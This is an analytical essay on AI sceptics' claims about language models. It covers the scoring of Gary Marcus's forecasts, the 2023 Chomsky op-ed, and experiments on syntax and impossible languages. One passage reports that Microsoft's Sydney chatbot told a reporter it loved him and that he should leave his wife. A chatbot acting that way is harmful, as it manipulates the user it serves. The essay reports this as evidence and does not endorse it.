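The largest scorecard is David Goldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*. He had the language models Claude and ChatGPT extract 2,218 claims from 474 posts that Marcus had published in his newsletter since May 2022, and score them against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. Among the claims that could be checked, Marcus was more often right than wrong.

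The results varied widely by subject. In the Frontpage discussion, Goldblatt reported that 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations were supported, while 41% of 63 claims about a financial bubble were contradicted. Marcus's claims about specific technical faults, such as security holes, held up best. The evidence most clearly contradicted his claim that deep learning was hitting a wall, which he made increasingly often as the contradictions accumulated.

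The overall score is nearly useless as a measure of forecasting, because most of the claims the models extracted aren't forecasts. One reader's list included "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." Another's included two claims about driver assistance in cars, both marked as supported, with no date by which either should come true. Repetition also distorts the score, because someone who writes every week that models invent facts is credited with a correct claim each time, while a wrong forecast that shapes everything else he writes may count only once.

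The grading is also impossible to audit. Goldblatt acknowledged that no person had checked the verdicts and that the Claude scores, which his main figures use, came without sources or reasoning for individual claims. ChatGPT's grading, which served as a cross-check, relied on what AI companies publish about their own products. Goldblatt also conceded that having language models judge claims about language models is circular. His results by subject are more believable than his total, because a consistent bias in the graders would not easily produce such large differences between subjects. Those differences could still reflect how strictly the graders read each kind of claim.

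The claims about a bubble concern investors, and a company can go bankrupt while its technology keeps improving. In August 2024, Marcus published an essay in his newsletter, *Marcus on AI*, on why the collapse of the generative AI bubble "may be imminent" (listed in the newsletter's 2024 *Sitemap*). On November 5, 2026, he wrote there that the bubble "may finally have popped" as share prices fell. Even if he is right this time, the collapse was not imminent in August 2024.

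### A warning without a deadline

Melanie Mitchell was at least as sceptical as Marcus about how close AI was to human intelligence, but in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) she did not forecast that progress would stop. She began with the companies that had promised self-driving cars by 2020, and asked why experts in AI have been overconfident so often since the 1950s. She blamed four mistakes:

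- treating success on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence
- assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines, and the reverse
- describing programs with words such as "understand" and "learn", which make them sound more capable than they are
- thinking of intelligence as something that happens only in the brain, apart from the body

To illustrate the first mistake, she borrowed a comparison from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

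Her second warning has held up well. By 2025 models could win gold medals in mathematics, but no robot could walk into a stranger's kitchen and cook dinner. Her first warning is harder to apply to language models, because a single network can write code, translate and answer questions about law, so "narrow" no longer describes it well. Researchers still disagree about whether such breadth leads to general intelligence.

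Her advice applies to sceptics as much as to enthusiasts. Anyone who believes a task is out of reach for machines because people need general intelligence to do it is making the second mistake, as Hofstadter did with chess. Marcus did something similar in 2018, when he inferred what networks would be unable to do from how children learn a new word. Mitchell had predicted neither a date nor a wall, so she had no such forecast to retract, but she also gave no way to tell whether the next model would be better.

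## The Chomsky op-ed of March 2023, claim by claim

*The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023), probably the best-known verdict by a linguist on language models, appeared in the *New York Times* on March 8, 2023, fourteen weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT and six days before it released GPT-4. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull called ChatGPT and its rivals "marvels of machine learning" that embody a "fundamentally flawed conception of language and knowledge". Ian Roberts is also a linguist, and Jeffrey Watumull was a director of AI at a technology company.

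Marcus had mostly warned that progress would slow. Chomsky and colleagues made a stronger claim, that understanding "cannot" arrive while programs like ChatGPT dominate AI. They wrote that the programs "differ profoundly from how humans reason and use language" and that these differences give them "ineradicable defects". This moves from a claim about how the programs work to a claim about what they can do in principle. The move depends on the same unstated premise as the older arguments about grammar and symbols, that a machine must work as people do in order to do what people do.

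| Claim by Chomsky and colleagues | Kind |
|---|---|
| A child's "operating system" for language is completely different from a program's | Explanatory |
| The programs describe and predict, but can't explain causes | In principle |
| They learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones | Capability, used as an argument about explanation |
| They can learn that the earth is flat or that it is round | In principle |
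| They can't explain English syntax, and may misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" | Capability |
| They can't balance creativity with moral constraint | In principle, argued from one conversation |
| They can help with programming and light verse | Capability |

In *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, Marcus quotes an email in which Chomsky calls the flaw "a matter of principle, irremediable". Chomsky wrote that better models would only reveal it more clearly, because they would get better at impossible languages too. Experiments have since contradicted the claim that models learn possible and impossible languages with "equal facility", for at least some invented languages. On Chomsky's view, no test score could count in a model's favor. But he and his co-authors also described mistakes that such programs might make, and anyone can check whether they do.

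### Apples and the shape of the earth

Chomsky and colleagues illustrate what the programs lack with the example of someone letting go of an apple. "The apple falls" describes what happens, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" predicts it. An explanation adds a cause and what would happen without it, as in the claim that the apple would not have fallen but for gravity. They argue that machine learning can only describe and predict, and that explanation is "the mark of true intelligence".

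The claim was already false if it was about what ChatGPT could write, because ChatGPT could explain on request why apples fall, much as textbooks do. So Chomsky and colleagues must mean that nothing lies behind such sentences except the probability of words. They argue that the programs learn by predicting, but the training goal doesn't settle what a network ends up representing. When researchers altered the Othello network's internal board, its predictions changed correctly, which is limited evidence that a network trained on prediction can handle what-if questions. The taxi-route network shows, however, that good predictions can also come from a faulty model. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a language model has a usable model of gravity, and Chomsky and colleagues cite none.

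Terry Sejnowski, a neuroscientist and a pioneer of neural networks, criticized the apple passage on a machine learning mailing list. Marcus, who was defending Chomsky, agreed that it was a weak point, "anecdotal and insufficiently nuanced", but thought Sejnowski's own examples were no better, because ChatGPT's answers vary so much from one attempt to the next that single examples prove little. He still endorsed a version of the conclusion, that language models "don't reliably understand the world". This is weaker than the original claim that the defect is ineradicable, because an unreliable system can become more reliable.

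The remark about the earth is harder to defend. Chomsky and colleagues say that machines can learn either that the earth is flat or that it is round, while people can rationally conjecture only certain kinds of explanation. But people did conjecture that the earth was flat, and some still believe it. In *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that a system fed false data will of course learn false things. Aaronson disclosed that he was on leave from the University of Texas to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

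A better version of the complaint would be that a base model, which is trained only to predict text, has no settled view. It will continue a flat-earther's forum post as if the earth were flat and an astronomy textbook as if it were round. That is a fair description of such a model, and it is one reason companies train their chatbots further.

Two of the complaints are also in tension. If the programs can learn anything, they should be able to learn the linguists' account of English. Chomsky and colleagues would answer that by "learn" they mean "memorize". The question is then whether a model can apply the account to new sentences.

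### Mars and computer programs

Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable for people. ChatGPT summarised the arguments on both sides, and when he pressed it for an opinion, it answered that an AI has no personal perspective. Chomsky and colleagues saw in these answers "moral indifference born of unintelligence" and "something like the banality of evil", a phrase Hannah Arendt used about Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who said he had only followed orders.

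Aaronson answered that the neutrality was OpenAI's choice. The company had used reinforcement learning to keep a consumer product out of controversies, and he thought the people who complained about this would complain much more loudly if ChatGPT took sides. Chomsky and his colleagues partly agree, writing that its programmers "crudely restricted" it, but they think the programmers had to because the system can't reason from moral principles.

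The conversation can't show whether the system could have formed opinions, because a system trained to withhold them will give the same answers either way. Three weeks earlier, Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which ran on an OpenAI model, had told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, which was evidence that neutrality isn't built into language models. Chomsky and colleagues could also count this in their favour, since they say that the programs either produce too much or commit to too little. But two badly adjusted products are weak evidence that such systems are "constitutionally unable" to find a balance.

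Chomsky and his co-authors conceded that the programs can be useful "in some narrow domains", such as computer programming and finding rhymes for light verse. Programming no longer looks narrow, and the rise in METR's time horizons comes mostly from software tasks.

The concession also fits badly with the argument about apples. Writing a program that works requires anticipating what it would do with input nobody has given it yet, and repairing one requires finding out what caused the error. These are the judgements that language models supposedly can't make. Today's systems can run the code and read the error messages, which helps, but they still have to work out what to change.

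One of Aaronson's readers objected that the essay was about capacities rather than output, so a chatbot only seems to interpret or learn. Aaronson replied sarcastically that language models must then only "seem-to-write-working-code". His reply succeeds for code, because a program that does its job on every input works, regardless of what wrote it. It doesn't carry over to understanding, because the critics deny that the right output is enough for understanding.

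### Defenders and critics

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Emily Bender, a fellow sceptic. According to Marcus, she complained that the essay dwelt too much on grammaticality and that the debate about an innate universal grammar was "completely beside the point". Aaronson quotes Christopher Manning, a Stanford linguistics professor who also works on AI, as saying it was "a little sad" that someone who had been a profound innovator was now trying to block new approaches. Manning's remark doesn't address any of the essay's claims. Aaronson first called Chomsky the godfather of a failed 60-year effort to build machines that converse. After readers protested, he added that he knew Chomsky had never worked on AI and that he had been referring to Chomsky's authority among people who reject the new methods.

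Marcus thought the essay was overwritten, barely engaged with the relevant experiments and contained little new. But he found no real argument against its "overall take", which he summed up as the view that the systems are useful, far from true artificial intelligence, and even further from revealing anything useful about the human mind. Many people who disliked the essay could have agreed with most of that in 2023.

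On the same mailing list, Geoffrey Hinton wrote that a former student had asked ChatGPT how many legs the rear left side of a cat has. ChatGPT answered four. Hinton then asked a young adult with a learning disability the same question, and the answer was also four. He asked whether Marcus would conclude from this mistake that the young person understood nothing.

Marcus replied that a broken clock is right twice a day but understands nothing about time. The comparison is poor, because a broken clock always gives the same answer, while ChatGPT's right answers change with the question. His better example was Google's Minerva model, which could do two-digit arithmetic but, he wrote, failed completely at multiplying four-digit numbers. This suggests that it relied on similar calculations it had seen. He recommended judging systems by their errors and by how they handle new kinds of case, since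 a system can reach a right answer in many ways. Researchers have since done this for syntax, the subject Chomsky and his colleagues knew best.

### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

Chomsky and colleagues made one prediction that a reader could check in a minute. It concerns a pair of sentences:

- John is too stubborn to talk to Bill.
- John is too stubborn to talk to.

John would do the talking in "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", but in "John is too stubborn to talk to", other people would talk to him. This is because "to" needs an object. When the sentence doesn't supply one, English speakers take John as the object, and the talker can then be anybody.

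Removing the object from "John ate an apple" has a different effect. In "John ate", John is still the eater, and we understand that he ate something or other. Chomsky and colleagues suggested that a program "may well predict", by analogy, that "John is too stubborn to talk to" means that he is too stubborn to talk to someone or other.

Chomsky had used these sentences in his 1986 book *Knowledge of Language* as another case of the poverty of the stimulus, since children don't draw the false analogy even though nobody teaches them not to. The 2023 op-ed suggested that machines might draw it.

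Even before anybody tried it, there were reasons to doubt that a program would misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" by analogy with "John ate". Ordinary text contains many closer matches, such as "The box was too heavy to lift" or "The soup was too hot to eat", and the surrounding sentences usually make clear that the box isn't doing the lifting. A program that learns by resemblance therefore has a good chance of finding the right pattern. Chomsky and colleagues also wrote that the programs may misread the sentence because they "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". But hardly any English speakers can explain this rule, and they still read the sentence correctly. Chomsky and colleagues themselves wrote that children build their grammar unconsciously.

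Chomsky and colleagues report no test of this prediction. In the MetaFilter discussion *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), which began before dawn that day, a user called justkevin gave ChatGPT the sentence within 40 minutes of the discussion's start. ChatGPT answered that John's stubbornness makes it difficult or impossible to communicate with him, which is the correct reading. Aaronson tried the sentence the same morning and also reported success. His report is weaker evidence, because he thought the difficulty was whether the words form a complete sentence or a fragment, which isn't the misreading Chomsky and colleagues had predicted.

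These were single attempts at a sentence that linguists had discussed in print for decades, so ChatGPT could have learned the answer from their writing. Similar but new sentences are better evidence.

### Models as linguists

The op-ed's larger claim was that the correct explanations of language "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data". Early tests seemed to support this. In *Nine Easy Pieces on Universal Grammar (UG) with GPT-4*, Harnad asked GPT-4 for an English sentence that breaks universal grammar, the inborn rules that all human languages follow in Chomsky's theory. GPT-4 offered "Apples eats she". This is bad English, but a few human languages do put the object first and the subject last, so universal grammar can't forbid that order.

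Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2023) tested the ability more thoroughly in *Large linguistic models*. Their early work was optimistic about GPT-4. For the final version, from 2025, they wrote 120 new problems and gave them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 and a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Three linguistics graduate students marked the answers, and an answer counted as right if at least two accepted it.

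| Task | o1 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the structures of an ambiguous sentence | 63% | 33% or less |
| Draw a sentence with phrases nested inside phrases | 87% | about 36% |
| Show where a moved word or phrase came from | 93% | 20% to 27% |
| Say where a sound rule applies in an invented language | 63% | under 14% |

One ambiguous sentence was "Eliza wanted her cast out", where Eliza wants either a plaster cast removed or a woman expelled. o1 drew a different tree for each meaning, while GPT-4's trees were too muddled to interpret. The set on moved words included the construction in "John is easy to please", which is closely related to the stubborn-John sentence because John is the understood object of the verb in both. For the sound rules, the researchers made up 40 words per language. In one language, consonants such as "f" and "s" doubled in length between vowels.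 o1 found this rule, which is of a kind linguists rarely write about.

The easiest questions Beguš and colleagues asked were whether each sentence was ambiguous or contained nested phrases. The correct answer was always yes, so a model that always said yes would get full marks. o1 was the only model to get some of the nesting questions wrong. The graders ignored mistakes outside the skill they were testing, and the prompts named the theory to use and the sounds to look at. With only 30 sentences per task, o1's lead on ambiguity is less certain than its lead on the other tasks.

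Even so, o1 could apply linguists' theories to sentences it had never seen. Chomsky and colleagues were therefore roughly right about the ChatGPT of March 2023, which ran on GPT-3.5, but wrong to write "cannot". They could still argue that text alone was not enough, and they may be right. Llama 3.1 was trained on an enormous amount of text and still failed, while o1 was also trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step, which Beguš and colleagues suspect made the difference. But this was more training of the same kind of network, without any built-in grammar.

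Murphy, Leivada, Marcus and colleagues (2025) were much more pessimistic in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*. They gave 26 prompts to o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released after o1. It handled the first seven, which were easy, but had trouble with most of the rest. When they asked for an ungrammatical sentence, it wrote a surreal but grammatical one. It also accepted "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts", which has one word too many. In a list of 16 sentences, it rejected all 11 ungrammatical ones but also three of the five that the researchers considered grammatical.

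Some of these failures are less serious than they first appear. One of the three rejected sentences was "John likes Mary's picture of himself", which syntax textbooks often mark as ungrammatical. Another, "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", makes sense only if Saul is a prize. o3-mini accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which lacks a verb, but psychologists have found that people often overlook a missing verb in sentences like this. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human scores for comparison and that the bad trees may reflect trouble with drawing rather than with syntax. The failure to write an ungrammatical sentence is harder to excuse, because people can easily write one.

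The two studies can both be right, because they tested different skills. Beguš and colleagues asked models to analyse sentences that have a structure, while most of Murphy's harder prompts asked o3-mini to recognise or produce sentences that break the rules or are only partly acceptable. Murphy and colleagues also write that understanding of this kind is possible "in principle" only for a system with a separate model of the world, and that o3 doesn't seem to have one. These claims go beyond their evidence, because twenty-six prompts to a small model can't establish what it lacks internally.

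They also can't establish what later models will get wrong. In Futrell and Mahowald's one-off "glart" test, Claude Opus 4.6 also pointed out that its answer might change if "glart" worked like the Spanish verb in "me gusta", where the thing that pleases is the subject. But the string they print is one word shorter than the one in Murphy's article, so this wasn't an exact rerun. The other 25 prompts also need retesting.

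Chomsky, however, has always meant more by "explanation" than applying someone else's theory. Linguists look for new principles that show why a language is as it is. Most linguistics students don't meet this high standard, and models had not met it by October 2025 either. Quanta Magazine's *In a First, AI Models Analyze Language As Well As a Human Expert* (2025) reported that none had yet come up with anything original about language. David Mortensen, a computational linguist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that he saw no reason why later models wouldn't eventually understand our language better than we do.

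## Whether language models explain human language, 2023 to 2026

A program could analyse sentences as well as any linguist without explaining anything about how people produce and understand them. Chomsky relied on this distinction long before ChatGPT. In 2011, at a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary, Steven Pinker asked him about the success of statistical models of language. Chomsky replied that there had been some successes and a lot of failures, and that the people building the models defined success in a way that was new to science, as "approximating unanalyzed data".

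### Prediction and insight

Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, gave the best-known answer in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He agreed that engineering success is not the goal of science, but he counted it as evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right.

Norvig used the English spelling rule "I before E except after C" as an example. In a trillion words of English text, always writing "ie" is right 79.3% of the time. Adding the exception for C lowers the figure to 75.3%, because words such as "science" and "ancient" are so common. A model that stored the probability of every four-letter sequence could be far more accurate, but Norvig grants that it would give no concise insight into how spelling works. The example supports both Chomsky's distinction between accuracy and insight and Norvig's complaint that a rule can feel insightful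 and be wrong.

Norvig borrowed the "two cultures" of his title from the statistician Leo Breiman. In Breiman's account, most statisticians assume that a fairly simple process produced their data and try to estimate its details. A minority accept any procedure that predicts new data well, and don't expect its form to resemble the process in nature. Norvig thought Chomsky really objected to this second attitude. *Straw men and Bee Science*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, shared Norvig's reaction "on the whole". But Breiman's description also limits what Norvig can claim, because if nobody expects a model's form to resemble the process behind the data, its accuracy alone can't tell us what that process is.

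### Piantadosi's argument

In March 2023 Steven Piantadosi, in *Modern language models refute Chomsky’s approach to language*, went much further than Norvig. The preprint's abstract claims that the models undermine "virtually every strong claim" for innate language that generative linguists have made. The version that appeared as a book chapter, Piantadosi (2024), drops the words "virtually every" but keeps the title. The argument has five steps:

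1. Fitting a model's parameters to data is a way of choosing between theories.
2. A trained language model is therefore a theory of language, and one precise enough to test.
3. On tests of grammar, it does better than anything generative linguists have built.
4. It does so without the inborn principles that they said a learner must have.
5. So Chomsky's approach is wrong about what learners need and about how to study language.

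For the idea that fitting is a way of choosing, Piantadosi imagines a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance. The physicist can write one equation that contains both theories:

F(r, α) = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

In 2012, Chomsky imagined someone who feeds endless videos of the view from a window into a computer and gets better predictions than the physics department, but no understanding. Piantadosi answers that fitting a model to data can be a way of choosing between theories. He gives the example of a formula for gravity with an adjustable number, α. If the measurements fit best when α is close to 0, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. A neural network can represent an enormous number of relationships, so training it amounts to a search through an enormous number of theories.

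But the physicist knows what each value of α means. Nobody can get a theory just by inspecting billions of weights, and Piantadosi concedes that working out what they mean will take more scientific work. Until someone does it, we have only a system that may contain a theory of English.

The evidence on grammar tests came from SyntaxGym, a public collection of tests on which a version of GPT-2 scored nearly 90%. Piantadosi complains that followers of Minimalism, Chomsky's theory since the 1990s, never entered a system of their own. The complaint is fair, since the field's stated goal is precise grammars, but a minimalist grammar describes which sentences are possible and needs additions before it can assign them probabilities.

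On innateness, he lists principles that linguists had taken to be innate but that nobody built into the models, such as limits on what a pronoun can refer to and the island constraints on question words. He also answers Chomsky's old argument that a child can't learn the values of 10⁹ parameters in a childhood of 10⁸ seconds. He replies, as Norvig had, that each sentence adjusts many parameters at once, so a learner doesn't have to set them one by one.

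Piantadosi admits that the models train on at least a few thousand times as much text as a child hears. He thinks the models use most of that text to learn about the world, citing a study in which networks picked up most syntax from 10 million to 100 million words, and predicts that learning from little data will prove possible "with small architectural tweaks". His argument that language and thought are separate abilities has weakened. It rested partly on the fact that models had mastered syntax but were easy to trip up with logic problems, and later models are much harder to trip up. His other evidence, that patients who have lost language to brain damage can still do mathematics or follow music, doesn't depend on the state of AI.

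### The replies of 2023

Roni Katzir (2023), a linguist at Tel Aviv University, proposed a minimum standard. A model of human language should make the judgements people make after hearing as much language as people hear. He asked ChatGPT to pick the better of two sentences built like these:

- The singer that Mary met and that John will write about has arrived.
- The singer that Mary met and that John will write about his holiday has arrived.

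When two such clauses are joined, a gap in one requires a gap in the other, so English speakers accept only the sentence without "his holiday". ChatGPT chose the wrong sentence. Katzir and his colleagues had found in 2022 that four other models also failed to learn the rule. Katzir added that even if a model learned it from more text, this would not help Piantadosi's case, since children learn it from far less.

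Katzir's better argument, which doesn't depend on how any model scores, is about patterns that seem never to occur in any language. For example, no known language has a word like "every" or "most", say "gleeb", that would make "Gleeb boys smoke" mean that there are more boys than smokers. The verb "outnumber" easily expresses that idea. Linguists explain such gaps by innate limits on what a word of that type can mean, and Katzir says that nothing in a language model would produce the gaps. Piantadosi had suggested that the pressures of communication, culture and memory shape languages, but according to Katzir, none of the papers Piantadosi cites derives these particular gaps.

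Katzir also pointed out that people who don't at first understand "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang" can often work it out with more time, while ChatGPT did no better when he told it to think longer. Reasoning models have since weakened this contrast, because the same network solves many more problems when it writes out more intermediate steps.

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, began with the same gap in data. A child hears at most about ten million words a year, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, roughly what a child would hear in 30,000 years. They then pointed out that, mathematically, no learner with limited time and data can learn from whatever examples it happens to get every pattern a computer could generate. Piantadosi had cited a proof by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi that a learner can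 find the right grammar among all computable ones. Kodner and colleagues replied that the proof holds only for certain kinds of examples and lets the learner do calculations that no computer can carry out.

They conclude that this mathematics supports the poverty of the stimulus argument, and ask what the biases of a successful small model would be, if not a form of universal grammar. But Pereira had already pointed out that the restrictions a learner needs don't have to be specific to language. If a general preference for short descriptions counts as universal grammar, the term no longer distinguishes nativists from their opponents.

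Kodner and colleagues also doubted that anybody would put much effort into small models, since the industry kept building larger ones, but academic researchers have done so in the BabyLM Challenge and elsewhere. Kodner and colleagues' remaining point, that researchers need a description of what people can do before they can say whether a model matches people, is harder to dispute. The descriptions that researchers test models against come largely from linguists.

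Other linguists partly agreed with Piantadosi. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, calls Piantadosi's attack "ruthless" but writes that generative linguists deserve it. He thinks the evidence against the poverty of the stimulus and Minimalism's use of simplicity partly support the attack, and he wants his colleagues to be more rigorous. In a reply, Hao doubts that a lack of rigour is the problem and attributes the field's crisis to generative linguists' limited ambitions for its place in the wider world.

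The shortest reply was Jon Rawski and Lucie Baumont's one-page "Modern language models refute nothing". They accused Piantadosi of the textbook fallacy of inferring that a model works as people do because it behaves as they do. Something that works differently could produce the same behaviour, just as someone who is wet may have been swimming or caught in the rain. They also pointed out that the sun-centred theory at first predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the theory it replaced.

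Piantadosi answered that science hardly ever proceeds by deduction. A theory becomes more credible when its predictions come true. That is correct, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Let M stand for "the model works as people do" and B for "the model behaves as people do":

P(M | B) / P(not M | B) = [P(B | M) / P(B | not M)] × [P(M) / P(not M)]

The behaviour is strong evidence only if P(B | not M) is low, that is, if a system that worked differently would be unlikely to behave the same way. Some critics think this probability is high. Futrell and Mahowald report that these critics compare language models to epicycles, the circles upon circles that Ptolemy used to describe the planets' paths. Enough epicycles can reproduce any path, so a good fit is not evidence of what moves the planets. To find out whether language models are that flexible, researchers need patterns that a flexible system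 could learn and people could not.

### Why impossible languages matter

Linguists call a language impossible if it has rules that no human language could have. A standard example is a rule that depends on counting words, such as negating a sentence by putting "no" after the third word. The rules of real languages refer to phrases, whatever their length.

If a network learns such a language as easily as English, it can't explain why no community speaks one. Nor can it explain how children learn so fast, if they do so by never considering most of the rules that fit what they have heard. Writing to Marcus, Chomsky compared language models to a physicist's theory that says only "Anything goes", which would fit every law of nature and everything impossible too.

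Piantadosi answers that every learner has its own biases, and that experiments can reveal them. A three-layer network, for example, can in principle approximate any computable function, but it predicts text badly, unlike a transformer.

The argument from impossible languages also assumes that people can't learn them, and the evidence for this is fairly thin. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2003 study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real language. Brain scans did show a difference, with activity in Broca's area, a region important for language, declining as people learned the impossible rules. Perhaps adults can solve such rules as puzzles, but a child could never acquire them as a native language. Researchers can't raise a child on an invented language to find out, so linguists mostly infer which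 languages are impossible from which ones don't occur.

### What the experiments found

Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers published the first of these experiments in 2020. The op-ed by Chomsky and colleagues linked to it as evidence that programs like ChatGPT learn both kinds of language equally well, but Mitchell and Bowers had trained recurrent networks, not transformers. Their networks learned to make verbs agree with subjects in altered languages, including one with partly reversed sentences, about as well as in natural ones.

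In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues, including Futrell and Mahowald, altered the BabyLM collection of about 100 million words of English in various ways and trained a new GPT-2 small, a transformer with 124 million weights, on each version. In some versions they shuffled the words of each sentence at random. In others they shuffled them in a fixed order that depended on the sentence's length, or reversed them. In the versions closest to what linguists mean by an impossible language, the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural came a fixed distance after the verb, for instance four words later.

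To compare the languages, the researchers measured perplexity. This is e raised to the power of the average loss L, where

L = −(1/N) × Σ log P(word | the words before it)

English was the easiest language for the networks to learn, as measured by perplexity (lower perplexity means better prediction). In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), Bowers and Mitchell, who now write as critics of language models, say that only two of the impossible languages were clearly harder and that the networks learned several others almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald reply that all of them were harder. Both descriptions can be true, since a language learned almost as easily as English is still harder than English.

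The two languages that Bowers and Mitchell agree were harder to learn are also the least informative. One shuffles the words of each sentence at random. Ten different words can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so even a perfect learner would predict badly. The other uses a fixed shuffle for each sentence length, so the learner has to find a different word order for every length, which Bowers and Mitchell say any theory would expect to be slow. They cite the "no free lunch" theorems, under which a learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. But the theorems don't specify which kinds, so it would still be informative if networks struggled with the same languages as people.

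Reversed English is a better test. A sentence has the same probability whether it is predicted from the beginning or from the end, so a perfect predictor would do as well on reversed text as on ordinary text. If a network does worse on reversed text, the difference reflects its own inductive biases, at least for the amount of text it trained on.

Kallini and colleagues compared the language that places a marker four words after the verb with a control language in which the marker comes directly after the verb. The linguist Tim Hunter objected that the two languages differ in how far the marker is from the verb as well as in whether the learner has to count. A fairer control would put the marker at a similar distance but in a place defined by phrases, such as after the verb's object. Without that control, nobody can tell whether the network has trouble with counting or with distance.

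Later studies have been mixed in the same way. According to Bowers and Mitchell, a 2025 study by Xiulin Yang and colleagues covering several languages again found the length-based shuffles hard and several other impossible languages easy. Imry Ziv and colleagues found that models learned partly reversed languages well, and in a 2024 study, language models did as well on backward scientific text as on forward text. Tianyang Xu and colleagues tested languages that are implausible rather than impossible. Some were harder for the models, but the researchers warned that errors in their altered texts might explain this.

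Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, trained GPT-2 small on ordinary English, on reversed English, and on English with the word "NOT" placed at the start of sentences with an even number of words and at the end of sentences with an odd number. They used a small set of simple sentences and the BabyLM text. The table gives the average loss at the end of training, where lower is better.

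| Training text | English | "NOT" placed by counting | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simple sentences | 0.83 | 1.63 | 1.81 |
| BabyLM, about 100 million words | 2.81 | 2.73 | 3.54 |

Reversed English was harder both times. The counting rule was much harder than English in the simple sentences but no harder in the larger text. LSTMs, the recurrent networks of the earlier experiments, showed little difference between the languages, which fits the 2020 result.

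Wang and Ma ran each experiment only once, so they rightly decline to draw statistical conclusions. They write in their abstract that the networks converged faster on English, but on the simple sentences the English network leveled off last, though at a much better score.

The result for the counting rule is weaker than it looks, because average loss can hardly detect whether a network has learned the rule. If a network had learned that "NOT" stands at one end or the other, but not how the end depends on the number of words, its loss would increase by at most one bit, or 0.69 on this scale, for each sentence. In a sentence of 20 words, that is about 0.03 per word, which random variation between runs could easily hide. For the same reason, failing to learn the rule can't account for most of the gap of 0.80 in the simple sentences. A better measure would be how often the network puts "NOT"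 at the correct end.

The claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily is not true of transformers in general, though it is closer to the truth for recurrent networks. But transformers learn some languages that linguists consider impossible nearly as well as English. Nobody has published a convincing case of a transformer that learns phrase rules easily but has difficulty with counting rules that span the same distance, which is the difference linguists care about most. In a 2026 commentary, Kallini and Christopher Potts suggest that it is more useful to ask what the models' pattern of successes and failures reveals about their biases than whether they pass.

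### The debate in Behavioral and Brain Sciences

Futrell and Mahowald open their article with two friends at lunch in 1968. Norm is a linguist who works out the rules beneath sentences, and Claudette wants to build a machine that talks. Both expect his rules to help her, but the machine she has by 2025 uses none of them. Futrell and Mahowald think language models can serve linguists as working examples of how a system can learn and represent grammar, and that linguists' concepts are needed to understand the models. They do not recommend that Norm ignore the machine, as a fish scientist can ignore submarines, or that Claudette throw out his theories.

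Few of the 25 commentaries took either extreme. The most dismissive, by Bolhuis and colleagues, objects among other things to the amount of data and energy language models need, and mentions the six or seven small nuclear reactors Google has ordered for its data centres. In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald estimate that training one of the small models linguists use costs about 36 cents in electricity.

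Lupyan, by contrast, holds that using language is what counts. If a model can pass for a person in conversation without conforming to minimalist syntax, he writes, "so much the worse for minimalist syntax". He compares the situation to a short story in which bears discover fire. One could insist that their fire isn't real, or reconsider what bears can do and what it takes to control fire. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who denies that the models use language, but it doesn't help explain how people use it, because a bear might make fire in a way no human ever has.

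Philip Resnik imagined aliens who learn to write by reading every human text, and asked why anyone would expect the mechanisms in their brains to correspond to those in ours. He also pointed out that sharks and dolphins both catch prey but find it differently, sharks by sensing electricity and dolphins by echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answered that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal if they were given sharks whose brains were easy to study, for example that catching prey doesn't require echoes. That would show them what the task requires, but they would still have to study dolphins to learn how dolphins do it, so the example supports Resnik about mechanisms.

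About eleven commentaries asked for something the research leaves out, including speech, sign language, dialects, languages such as Icelandic, conversation with a purpose, and training data like a child's. Jeff Lidz and Katherine Howitt were among those who stressed how differently children and models develop. They also accused Futrell and Mahowald of siding "aggressively" with people who think models make linguistic theory unnecessary. Futrell and Mahowald deny this but accept most of the requests as plans for further work.

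Rawski wrote again, with Jeffrey Heinz, a co-author of the 2023 reply to Piantadosi, to question a distinction that Futrell and Mahowald rely on, between hard limits on which grammars a learner can consider and soft preferences among them. They argue that every learner has hard limits, because there are always hypotheses it can't represent. Futrell and Mahowald reply that this is true but unimportant for large networks. A network can be flexible enough to memorise random data and still generalise well from real data, so its preferences matter more than its limits. They conclude that people's inborn biases may also be softer, and less specific to language, than generative linguists have assumed. The models make this a real possibility, but showing that it's true requires evidence about people.

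Tom McCoy suggested that networks may succeed because they have learned the structures that generative linguists describe. Futrell and Mahowald say that this would be a "striking victory" for those linguists, but that it has not yet been shown. For now, they give more credit to the connectionists of the 1980s, who had backed this kind of learner.

### A mistaken argument and a mistaken assumption

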